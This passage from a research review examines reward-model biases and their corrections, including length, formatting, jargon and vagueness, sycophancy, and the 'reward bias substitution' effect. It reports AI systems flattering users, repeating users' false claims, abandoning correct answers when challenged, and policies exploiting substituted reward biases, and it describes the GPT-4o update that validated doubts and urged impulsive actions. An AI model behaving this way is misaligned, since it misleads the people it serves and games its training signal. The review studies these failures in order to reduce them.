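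Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection of preference pairs. Across the five features, the models preferred the exaggerated answer more than 60 per cent of the time and disagreed with people on 39.4 per cent of pairs. They preferred the more structured answer in 89.5 per cent of pairs, but disagreed with people on only about 15 per cent, because people liked the lists too. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than choosing at random. For sycophancy, they picked the agreeable answer slightly less often than people did, yet disagreed with people on about 40 per cent of the pairs.

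The same study tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. They chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75 to 85 per cent of pairs, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

Vagueness fits the definition of concept bias less well than length, formatting or jargon. Making an answer vaguer removes specific information, so the content changes along with the style. A reward model that scores the vaguer version higher is making an ordinary mistake about quality as well as responding to style.

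### From the training data to the score

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to find where these preferences came from. When only one answer in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent.

Imbalances this small can produce a skew as high as 89.5 per cent, because skew counts wins and ignores their margin. A reward model that fitted the 65.5 per cent exactly, from structure alone, would give structured answers a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64. Between otherwise equal answers, that bonus makes the structured one win every time. A high skew therefore shows that a preference is consistent, but its effect on a policy depends on the size of the bonus. At β = 0.5, a bonus of 0.64 would multiply the odds of a structured answer by about 3.6.

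The researchers also correlated each feature with the verdicts on the rewritten pairs. The mean correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. They conclude that reward models turn slight patterns in the data into exaggerated preferences. Part of the difference in size is simply because a reward model applies its bonus consistently while human votes vary. Random variation pulls a correlation towards zero, but it can't explain the opposite signs.

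The training data could explain the reward models' bias toward jargon. Annotators slightly favoured responses with jargon, perhaps because technical terms often come with expert content, but people liked a response less when it was rewritten to add jargon to the same content. The correlation in the training data is therefore spurious. For vagueness, length and sycophancy, the correlation with human preference was about the same in the training data as on the rewritten pairs, so the imbalance in the data doesn't explain why the reward models scored vague answers so highly.

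Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove these preferences with counterfactual data augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to exaggerate it. They paired each rewritten answer with the original chosen answer to make an extra training pair in which only the rejected answer showed the feature. To keep the data varied, they added examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and then trained the reward models further on the combined data.

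Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and the average distance between the reward models' skew and the human one fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The average conceals opposite movements, however:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
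| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The two increases follow from the method, because each new pair trains the reward model to treat the feature as a sign of a bad answer rather than as irrelevant. If annotators chose the gardening answer in 800 of 1,000 gardening pairs, adding 600 pairs with gardening only in the rejected answer balances the data and brings the fitted gap to zero. Adding 1,000 brings it to ln(800/1,200), or −0.41, so the reward model penalises gardening. Structure and sycophancy had little or no excess to remove, because the original skew matched the human rate for structure and was below it for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the result as overcorrection. They did not train a policy against the repaired reward models.

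### Removing a direction from a finished reward model

Retraining a reward model takes new data and computing time for every bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried to correct reward models after training by changing their internal activations. They tested five models, four close to the best available and one older model based on DeBERTa.

The length experiment used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). The test was whether the reward model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often when the correct answer was short and when it was padded. The model did not have to ignore length altogether.

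None of the five models passed. The DeBERTa model performed at chance when the answers were short but usually picked the correct answer when that answer was padded. Several newer models instead picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues found that such efforts can overcorrect.

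The correction starts with h, the list of numbers that represents the text just before the reward model's final layer computes the score. The researchers averaged h over the padded correct answers and again over the short correct answers, then subtracted one average from the other. Both groups answer the same questions correctly, so much of what relates to content and correctness cancels out, and the difference mostly reflects length. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a linear probe p. They then removed the part of h that lies along it:

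h_new = h − α (p · h) p,

where p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p, and α sets the strength. At α = 1 nothing remains in that direction.

If the final layer is linear, the score is r = w · h + b, where w holds the layer's weights and b is a constant. Substituting h_new gives

r_new = r − α (w · p)(p · h).

The correction therefore depends on w · p, the overlap between the probe and the direction used to compute the score. It offsets the effect of padding whether padding raised or lowered the score, so the same procedure can repair both the DeBERTa model and the newer ones. It significantly narrowed the length gaps without lowering accuracy on the short answers.

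Fein and colleagues applied the same method to expressions of doubt, comparing "The answer is ..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". Before the correction, all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was stated with doubt. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent when the correct answer was the doubtful one. After the correction, each reward model scored direct answers higher on questions where it had ranked the options correctly, and doubtful answers higher where it had not. This pattern is desirable because the correction removed a general penalty for doubt and left a signal related to knowledge.

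The right strength of removal varies between models. The researchers also attached a low, medium or high confidence label to answers and measured how well the preferred label tracked correctness. Full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the one built on Llama. Half-strength removal left the Llama model's correlation at 0.35. The removed direction evidently held useful information in the Llama model and mostly bias in the Qwen model.

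They also found position bias, a preference for an answer based on its place in a list of options. Accuracy varied by 2 to 28 per cent with the position of the correct answer, and removing a probe reduced the variation in three of the five models.

On RewardBench 2, a newer version of the general test, the corrections lowered average accuracy only slightly, from 70.1 per cent to 69.3 per cent at worst. Fein and colleagues call this non-inferior, but they allowed a margin of 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the public ranking. With a margin that wide, the small size of the drop is better evidence that the corrections do little harm than the non-inferiority result is.

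They then applied the length correction to best-of-N selection, in which a policy writes N answers and the reward model picks one. With 64 answers per question, the correction raised the accuracy of the selected mathematics answers from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. For AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts, they built new probes, because a probe made from mathematics answers may not suit open conversation. The length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five reward models.

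### Where a single direction is not enough

The formula also shows that this method must fail when the probe for a bias overlaps with the direction that tracks correctness. Suppose the activations have two axes, and the score depends only on the one that tracks correctness, so w = (1, 0). If the probe is (0, 1), removing it leaves the score unchanged. But if the biased answers in the training data were usually also correct, the probe might be (0.8, 0.6). Removing it changes the effective weights from (1, 0) to (0.36, −0.48), so the score keeps about a third of its sensitivity to correctness and starts to depend on the other axis, which is unwanted. If the probe coincided with w, every answer would get the same score.

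Sycophancy appears to be hard to remove from reward models without side effects. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own, then added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favoured it 24 to 63 per cent of the time. Removing an agreement probe could not reduce this without other effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

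The study found another bias that a single direction is unlikely to remove, a dependence on the style of particular language models. For each answer, the researchers calculated how probable the text was under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Some texts are predictable for every model, so they subtracted the median of the other models' values from each model's own:

style score for model m = (log-probability per byte under m) − (median of the same quantity under the other models).

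A high style score for model m means that the answer resembles m's output more than that of the other models. Over 4,800 answers, the correlation between reward and style score averaged about 0.1 in absolute value. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Squaring these correlations suggests that roughly 1 per cent of the variation in reward ranks is associated with style on average, and 4 to 16 per cent in the stronger cases.

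Fein and colleagues interpret this as familiar styles contaminating the rewards. If so, a policy could gain reward by sounding like a particular model. But their test did not control for answer quality. If text that resembles a capable model's output tends to be better, an unbiased reward model would also show a positive correlation. They note that the style signal is entangled with content, which makes it hard to say how much of the correlation is bias.

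### Editing neurons and final weights

Two other methods from 2026 change a reward model after training. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) adjust individual neurons. They chose five features that a program can count: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. On 500 examples, they correlated every neuron's activation with each feature and selected the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations. When the reward model scores a new answer, the method replaces the activations of these neurons with their median values.

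The idea comes from causal analysis. A difference in length between two answers can affect their scores through the selected neurons, but not if those neurons have the same value for both answers. Length can still affect the scores through the other neurons. The method changed 1.7 per cent of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and 0.085 per cent in the larger FsfairX. Most of these neurons were in early layers, which suggests that reward models detect these features through shallow processing.

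RM-Bench, another public test, shows how well this worked. In its "easy" part the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its "hard" part the incorrect answer does, so a reward model that ignored style would score about the same on both. Shinoda and colleagues compared their method with a fixed length penalty and with Huang and colleagues' calibration method, which estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it.

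| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Length calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Neuron medians | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Length calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
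| FsfairX | Neuron medians | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Shinoda and colleagues' method avoids the loss on easy questions, as they emphasise, but leaves most of the bias in place. The gap between easy and hard questions narrowed only from 41 to 39 points for GRM, and widened slightly for FsfairX. Length calibration, by contrast, almost closed the gap for GRM and reversed it for FsfairX.

They also used the reward models to label preference pairs and trained two policies, Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B, on those labels. The correction raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval in all four combinations of reward model and policy, by between 0.4 and 4.4 points. Scores on MT-Bench rose in two combinations and fell in two. The FsfairX reward model labelled the longer answer as better in 63.4 per cent of pairs after the correction, against 63.2 per cent before, so a weaker length bias can't explain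 the gains with that model.

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits only the weights w of the final layer. It starts from a list of attributes, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji. A small network learns to represent the difference between two answers with a few active coordinates, and extra training terms tie one coordinate to each attribute. The length coordinate, for example, must track natural differences in word count and move in the right direction when a rewrite lengthens or shortens an answer.

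The method then finds the direction C in which h varies together with that coordinate, and subtracts part of it from the weights:

w_new = w − λ · (w · C)/(C · C) · C.

For each attribute, the researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a set limit. For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies the top edit or combines several. Choosing the edits requires sample answers but no labels, and 100 examples usually led to the same choice as the full set.

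In effect, this is the projection that Fein and colleagues use. With a linear final layer, subtracting C from the weights gives the same scores as removing C from the activations, with λ in the role of α. The directions are also related, because the covariance of h with a yes/no label points the same way as a difference of means. Liu and colleagues add a way to choose the strength and the relevant attributes for each dataset, though the method can only find attributes that someone has already listed.

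Across five reward models, the combined edits raised average accuracy from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent on the hard part of RM-Bench and from 67.0 to 73.9 per cent on JudgeBiasBench, another test of biased judgements. The largest gain, from 32.8 to 50.8 per cent, was on a set of human preferences that conflict with style, built by Liu and colleagues. Random scores would have reached 50 per cent on this set, a gain of 17 points, so the result mainly shows that the edit removed a harmful preference. Two of the five reward models did clearly better than chance after the edit. On JudgeBiasBench, retraining with an existing method beat the edits for two of the other three.

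Liu and colleagues also trained policies, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results:

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
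| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

This is direct evidence that correcting a reward model can change the policy. Training with the original reward model made both policies wordier, and using the edited one prevented most or all of the increase without lowering the quality ratings. The evidence comes from only one judge and one reward model, which had the lowest original scores on two of the three tests. The fall in sycophancy seems to conflict with the failed agreement probe, but the ratings do not show whether the policies also agreed less with users who were right.

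### When a correction moves the bias elsewhere

Most of these studies check whether the targeted bias has shrunk. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this is not enough, because training may then exploit a different bias more strongly. They call this reward bias substitution.

A small calculation in the style of their proof shows the mechanism. Suppose the reference model's answers vary in length, confidence and quality, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Confident answers tend to be shorter because hedging takes words, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Longer answers tend to be somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.3 between length and quality. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. The reward model adds up the three features.

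If the features follow a normal distribution, the optimal policy π* is normal too. Training shifts the mean of each feature by the sum of its correlations with all the rewarded features, including 1 for itself, divided by β. With β = 1, we can compare the policy trained on the full reward with the one trained after a correction has removed length from it:

| Mean under the trained policy | Length rewarded | Length removed |
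|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Quality | 1.3 | 1.0 |

After the reward for length is corrected, the policy becomes twice as confident, even though the reward for confidence is unchanged, because the reward for length had limited confidence. Quality falls because longer responses had been somewhat better.

If only the reference model changes, so that its longer answers are slightly worse (a correlation of −0.3 between length and quality), removing length raises quality from 0.7 to 1.0. The reward model and the correction are unchanged, so any test that scores a fixed set of texts gives the same result in both cases. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that a benchmark using only fixed texts can't always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even with access to the true quality of every text.

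The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common. It also applies only when the test texts differ from the reference model's own answers. If the texts come from the reference model and β is known, developers can reweight them by exp(r/β) to estimate what training would do, although the estimates become unreliable when training moves the policy far from the reference model.

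For a practical demonstration, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the Skywork reward model built on Llama. They subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. Between no penalty and the highest one, these measures changed:

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
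| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. The penalty caused the damage, since training without it left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels.

The cause of the damage is less certain than the damage itself. The penalty was heavy. At the highest setting, 34 tokens lowered the reward by 2.7 points, and on the Bradley-Terry scale an answer with a lead of 2.7 wins about 94 per cent of the time. Fein and colleagues had also listed this reward model among those that already overcorrect for length, so the experiment tests a strong push towards short answers rather than the removal of a measured length bias. Shorter answers may also be less accurate because the policy has less room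 to work towards a solution. But Fein and colleagues also found that reward models give lower scores to expressions of doubt, so dropping hedges would both save tokens and raise the score.

Shinoda and colleagues' data may contain a second example. When they applied a length penalty to GRM, the trained Gemma policy wrote shorter answers but used more exclamation marks, 0.66 per answer instead of 0.50. The numbers are small, and the same penalty on FsfairX had no such effect.

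Substitution requires that biases be correlated. Lamparth and colleagues looked for such a correlation in 14,375 responses that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. A penalty on length could therefore encourage sycophancy, although this did not happen in their training runs.

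Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published studies of bias correction. Five had worse results in at least one setting, either as originally reported or on re-testing. Twelve measured an improvement in the policy's answers but did not report enough about other biases to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each correction with at least two reference models and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy together, but a bias that nobody measures could still grow.

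### Why zero correlation is the wrong target

Many length corrections aim to remove the correlation between length and reward, but part of that correlation can reflect quality, as in the calculation above. To test whether a correction has removed too much, Lamparth and colleagues propose applying it at several partial strengths and training a model or selecting answers with each. If some partial strength improves the answers, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction removed information that the reward model needed.

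How researchers calculate the correlation also matters. Suppose requests for essays get long answers with high scores, and simple factual questions get short answers with low scores. Length and reward are then correlated over the whole dataset, even if the reward model ignores length when it compares two answers to the same prompt. Only comparisons within a prompt affect best-of-N selection and policy training. Subtracting the overall trend would create a bias against the longer answer to every prompt.

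Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they re-tested Huang and colleagues' length calibration on five reward models. On AlpacaEval, the average strength of the overall correlation between length and reward fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within prompts, the four newer reward models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original one. The adjusted win rate of the selected answers fell for two reward models and rose for two others. On mathematics problems, one reward model lost 3.6 points of accuracy. Fein and colleagues' probes did better, improving results for four of the five reward models, though three of the researchers who ran this comparison had also helped to develop the probes.

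Policy results are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Shinoda and colleagues' experiments, adding a length penalty to GRM shortened the Gemma policy's average AlpacaEval answer from 1,779 to 1,400 characters, below its average of 1,507 before any preference training. Its length-adjusted win rate rose from 58.8 to 61.5 per cent, but its plain win rate fell from 57.2 to 50.0. Length that adds no value may inflate the plain rate, and the adjustment can also remove the benefit of useful length, so neither figure alone shows which policy gives better answers.

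Fein and colleagues' standard for mathematics avoids this problem by holding correctness fixed and changing only the length. A correction that is good by this standard can raise the overall correlation between length and reward. The Skywork model built on Llama had penalised long correct answers, and the correction raised its correlation on RewardBench 2 from 0.267 to 0.305.

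## Agreement with the user as a source of reward

Agreement bias is harder to test for than length bias. Researchers can pad a correct answer without making it wrong, but rewriting it to agree with the user can make it false. If a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, for example, any answer that agrees is wrong. Users are also often right, so agreement often accompanies correctness, and a reward model can learn to favour agreement even from annotators who make no mistakes.

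Suppose users who state a view are right 80 per cent of the time, and annotators always choose the correct answer. A reward model that can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones will learn to score the answer that agrees with the user 1.39 points higher, as in the gardening example. This is well calibrated as a guess about correctness, but at β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 16, which raises a policy's rate of agreement from 50 to 94 per cent. Even a reward model with some knowledge of the subject may favour the wrong answer. If that knowledge adds 1 point to the correct answer's score, the agreeing answer still scores 0.39 higher whenever the user is wrong.

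Researchers therefore distinguish between kinds of agreement. SycEval, a test that challenges a model's first answer, calls it progressive sycophancy when the model gives way and reaches a correct answer, and regressive sycophancy when it abandons a correct one, as Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) explain in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, study "inappropriate agreement", which also covers opinions and self-assessments that call for correction or qualification. Some typical cases show when a reward for agreement is an error:

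| Situation | Effect of agreeing | Is a reward for agreement an error? |
|---|---|---|
| The user states a true claim | The answer is correct | No |
| The user states a false claim | The answer repeats the falsehood | Yes |
| The user rightly objects to a wrong answer | The model corrects itself | No |
| The user wrongly objects to a correct answer | The model abandons the correct answer | Yes |
| The user prefers a formal tone | The answer follows a genuine preference | No |
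| The user likes a weak poem and asks for a rating | The rating is too high | Yes |
| The user takes one side where experts disagree | The answer may hide the disagreement | Yes, if it presents that side as settled |

Researchers can still run a counterfactual test on the poem by changing only the user's stated opinion of it, which should not change the rating. For factual claims, they usually need to know whether the user is right.

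### What preference data and preference models reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA 2 fell by up to 27 per cent.

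To find out whether human feedback contributed, the researchers took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. For each feature i, φᵢ is +1 if answer A shows more of it, −1 if answer B does and 0 if neither does. They then fitted

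P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + ... + α₂₃φ₂₃),

where the weight αᵢ measures how much feature i matters when the others are held fixed. This is the Bradley-Terry model with a score made of named features. It predicted 71.3 per cent of held-out choices, almost as many as a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, which reached about 72 per cent.

A single feature of a response changed its chance of being preferred by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Annotators also favoured truthful answers. A rise from 50 to 56 per cent corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, which multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.6 at β = 0.5 and by 11 at β = 0.1, where a lower β means stronger optimisation for the reward. How noticeable this small preference becomes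 therefore depends largely on how strongly developers optimise for the reward.

Sharma and colleagues next tested the preference model used in training Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, each stated by a user. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

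These figures overstate the evidence that the preference model favours agreement. The bare corrections gave no details, while each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts according to a related preference model, so the 95 per cent partly reflects a preference for fuller and more polished text. The 45 per cent may partly reflect factual errors, because the researchers ranked difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each misconception being true. A preference model that made the same errors as Claude 2 would choose the agreeing answer even if the user's view had no effect on its scores.

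Optimising against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model reduced both conformity to users' mistaken beliefs and repetition of their errors. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, biased feedback and repetition of users' errors both increased. The researchers also made a "non-sycophantic" version of the preference model by adding a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Selecting with this version consistently gave less sycophantic answers, so the original preference model had ranked better answers below more sycophantic ones.

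### Later tests of where sycophancy comes from

Bhattacharjee and colleagues returned to the human data with a grader that first judges whether a user's claim is valid and then how far the answer endorses it. They applied it to hh-rlhf, to votes from Chatbot Arena and to Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators in five countries. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more or less agreeable than the alternative:

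| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, annotators chose the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in the first two datasets, close to the earlier estimate for hh-rlhf. For valid factual claims, where agreeing is appropriate, the differences were +14.5, +14.2 and +4.1 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data only weakly support the idea that annotators teach models to flatter. They add that if a dataset is full of valid claims, annotators could prefer agreement for good reasons and a reward model could still learn to reward agreement in general, as in the 80 per cent example.

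The study's results for moral questions are less reassuring. When a user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, the largest difference in any category the study lists. In Community Alignment, the difference for the same category was −2.3 points. The preference for agreement evidently depends a great deal on who judges and in what setting, though the study did not train any models on the three datasets.

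Yang and colleagues looked for the training stage at which sycophancy appears. They tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small open models whose developers publish a copy from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, comes before preference training. On each of three tests, the models' sycophancy scores after supervised fine-tuning were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

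A change in percentage points can understate an effect when the score is already high. Tülu 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 84.8 to 92.0 per cent in preference training, which doubles the odds of agreement. But other scores fell, and the results are evidence against human preferences being the main source of sycophancy in these models. They do not rule out preference training in general as a source, because much of the fine-tuning data consists of answers written by larger models that had already been through it, and some of the sycophancy may have come from those answers. The three developers also used direct preference optimization or a variant of it, without a separate reward model.

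If the reference model is already sycophantic, developers can still prevent training from making it worse. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, look for the policy closest to the ordinary optimum π* that agrees with mistaken users no more often than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model agrees with 30 per cent of false claims, and a reward bonus of 1.39 for agreement at β = 0.5 raises this to 87 per cent. The closest acceptable policy lowers the probability of every agreeing answer by the same factor until their share returns to 30 per cent. Subtracting 1.39 from the reward for agreeing answers on these prompts has the same effect. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to identify prompts where the user is wrong, and it does not reduce the original 30 per cent.

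### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

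OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

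For example, suppose the primary signal lowers the reward for a flattering answer by 1 point, and each of three changes raises it by 0.4. With any one change, flattery still loses 0.6 points. With all three, it gains 0.2, and training starts to encourage it even though the primary signal hasn't changed. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.

OpenAI's tests did not prevent the update's release. The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those required for deployment measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. An A/B test is poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relies partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that the update had turned into a reward.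 If users favour flattery, both the reward and the test results will improve as the model becomes more flattering.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about the sequence of events. It can report from its own records that it added the feedback signal, that the evaluations missed the problem and that testers had doubts. But it offers only an "early assessment" that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI post from the week after the release, had more firmly attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post compares models trained with and without the new signal, which would directly test either explanation.

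OpenAI had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in a controlled test of 14 models, including GPT-4o. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average, and by 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. These results show that sycophancy can increase after training, with no change in the reward. They don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because the profiles described invented people.

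OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial phase and announce even subtle updates. In the earlier post, it promised to revise how it used feedback so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily. That change might reduce the reward for flattery, but only if users come to dislike flattery over time.

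### A reward built from named criteria

Gaebler and colleagues' rubric makes any reward for agreement visible as a weight. To build it, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 separately scored criteria, and kept 89 that varied enough in their experiments or that they wanted to adjust. The reward for an answer is a weighted sum,

r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + ... + w₈₉φ₈₉(x, y),

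where φᵢ is the answer's score on criterion i and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion.

They fitted the weights to rankings. For each prompt, the model to be trained was given the constitution and picked the best of several candidate answers. They removed that answer and had the model pick again until all the candidates were ranked. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry to such rankings by making each remaining answer's probability of being picked next proportional to exp(r). With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the top answer comes first with probability 0.67, and the middle one then beats the last with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking has probability 0.49. The fitted weights are those that make the observed rankings most probable.

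Gaebler and colleagues measured sycophancy with a version of Sharma and colleagues' poem test. The model rates a text from 1 to 5, once after the user claims to like it and once after the user claims to dislike it. The framing gap is the average difference between the two ratings and should be zero. They trained on poems and mathematical solutions, and kept arguments out of training to test whether the effects carried over to them.

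Sycophancy received a positive weight when Gemma was the judge, but this may be because sycophantic answers had some other quality that Gemma ranked highly. A fitted weight also reflects the effect of anything that the other 88 criteria miss. Whatever the cause, using the weight unchanged would have rewarded sycophancy.

The main correction was an added penalty:

r_new = r − k · s · (g_toward + g_away).

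Here g_toward measures how far the model's verdict moved towards what the user wanted to hear, compared with its verdict on a neutral version of the prompt, and g_away measures movement in the opposite direction. The standard deviation of the original rewards, s, sets the penalty's scale, and k sets its strength. Without g_away, a model could lower its penalty by contradicting users without reason. The penalty uses the model's own neutral verdict as the baseline, so the grader doesn't need to assess the poem's quality, and deserved praise isn't penalized. But the grader must separate the user's opinion from any evidence the user supplies, because the rating should change if the user points out a real error in a proof.

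Stronger penalties substantially reduced the framing gap in all three models, including on arguments, though some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained. The researchers attribute part of it to imprecise grading. As a separate remedy, they refitted the weights so that desirable behaviours could not have negative weights and undesirable ones, such as sycophancy, could not have positive weights. The rankings still determined how much each criterion mattered. Repeating the analyses with this version gave similar results.

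### What a rubric can and cannot prevent

The gender experiment tested whether a rubric can also block a bias that developers haven't noticed. A model read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one in an occupation with at least 90 per cent women and the other in an occupation with at most 10 per cent women. Only the name and pronouns indicated gender. The researchers corrupted the preference labels by flipping each choice that went against the stereotype with probability q, which they varied from 0 to 1.

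As q rose, policies trained with ordinary reward models made more stereotyped recommendations, even when choosing films for a friend, a task not in the training data. The rubric had no criterion for which jobs men or women should get, and policies trained with it changed little, even without sign constraints.

The comparison was not quite equal. The researchers fine-tuned the ordinary reward models on 400 pairs from the job task, all subject to corruption, but fitted the rubric weights to 200 pairs from that task and 600 uncorrupted rankings from the other experiments. The cleaner data may therefore explain some of the rubric's stability, although the criterion missing from the rubric is probably the larger cause.

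This protection also prevents the rubric from learning good distinctions that its criteria leave out. Omitted behaviours can become the proxies that Gaebler and colleagues warn about. Leaving out stereotypes helped when the danger came from the labels, but omission would not help if a policy learned an unlisted habit, such as a confident tone, that raised its scores on the listed criteria.

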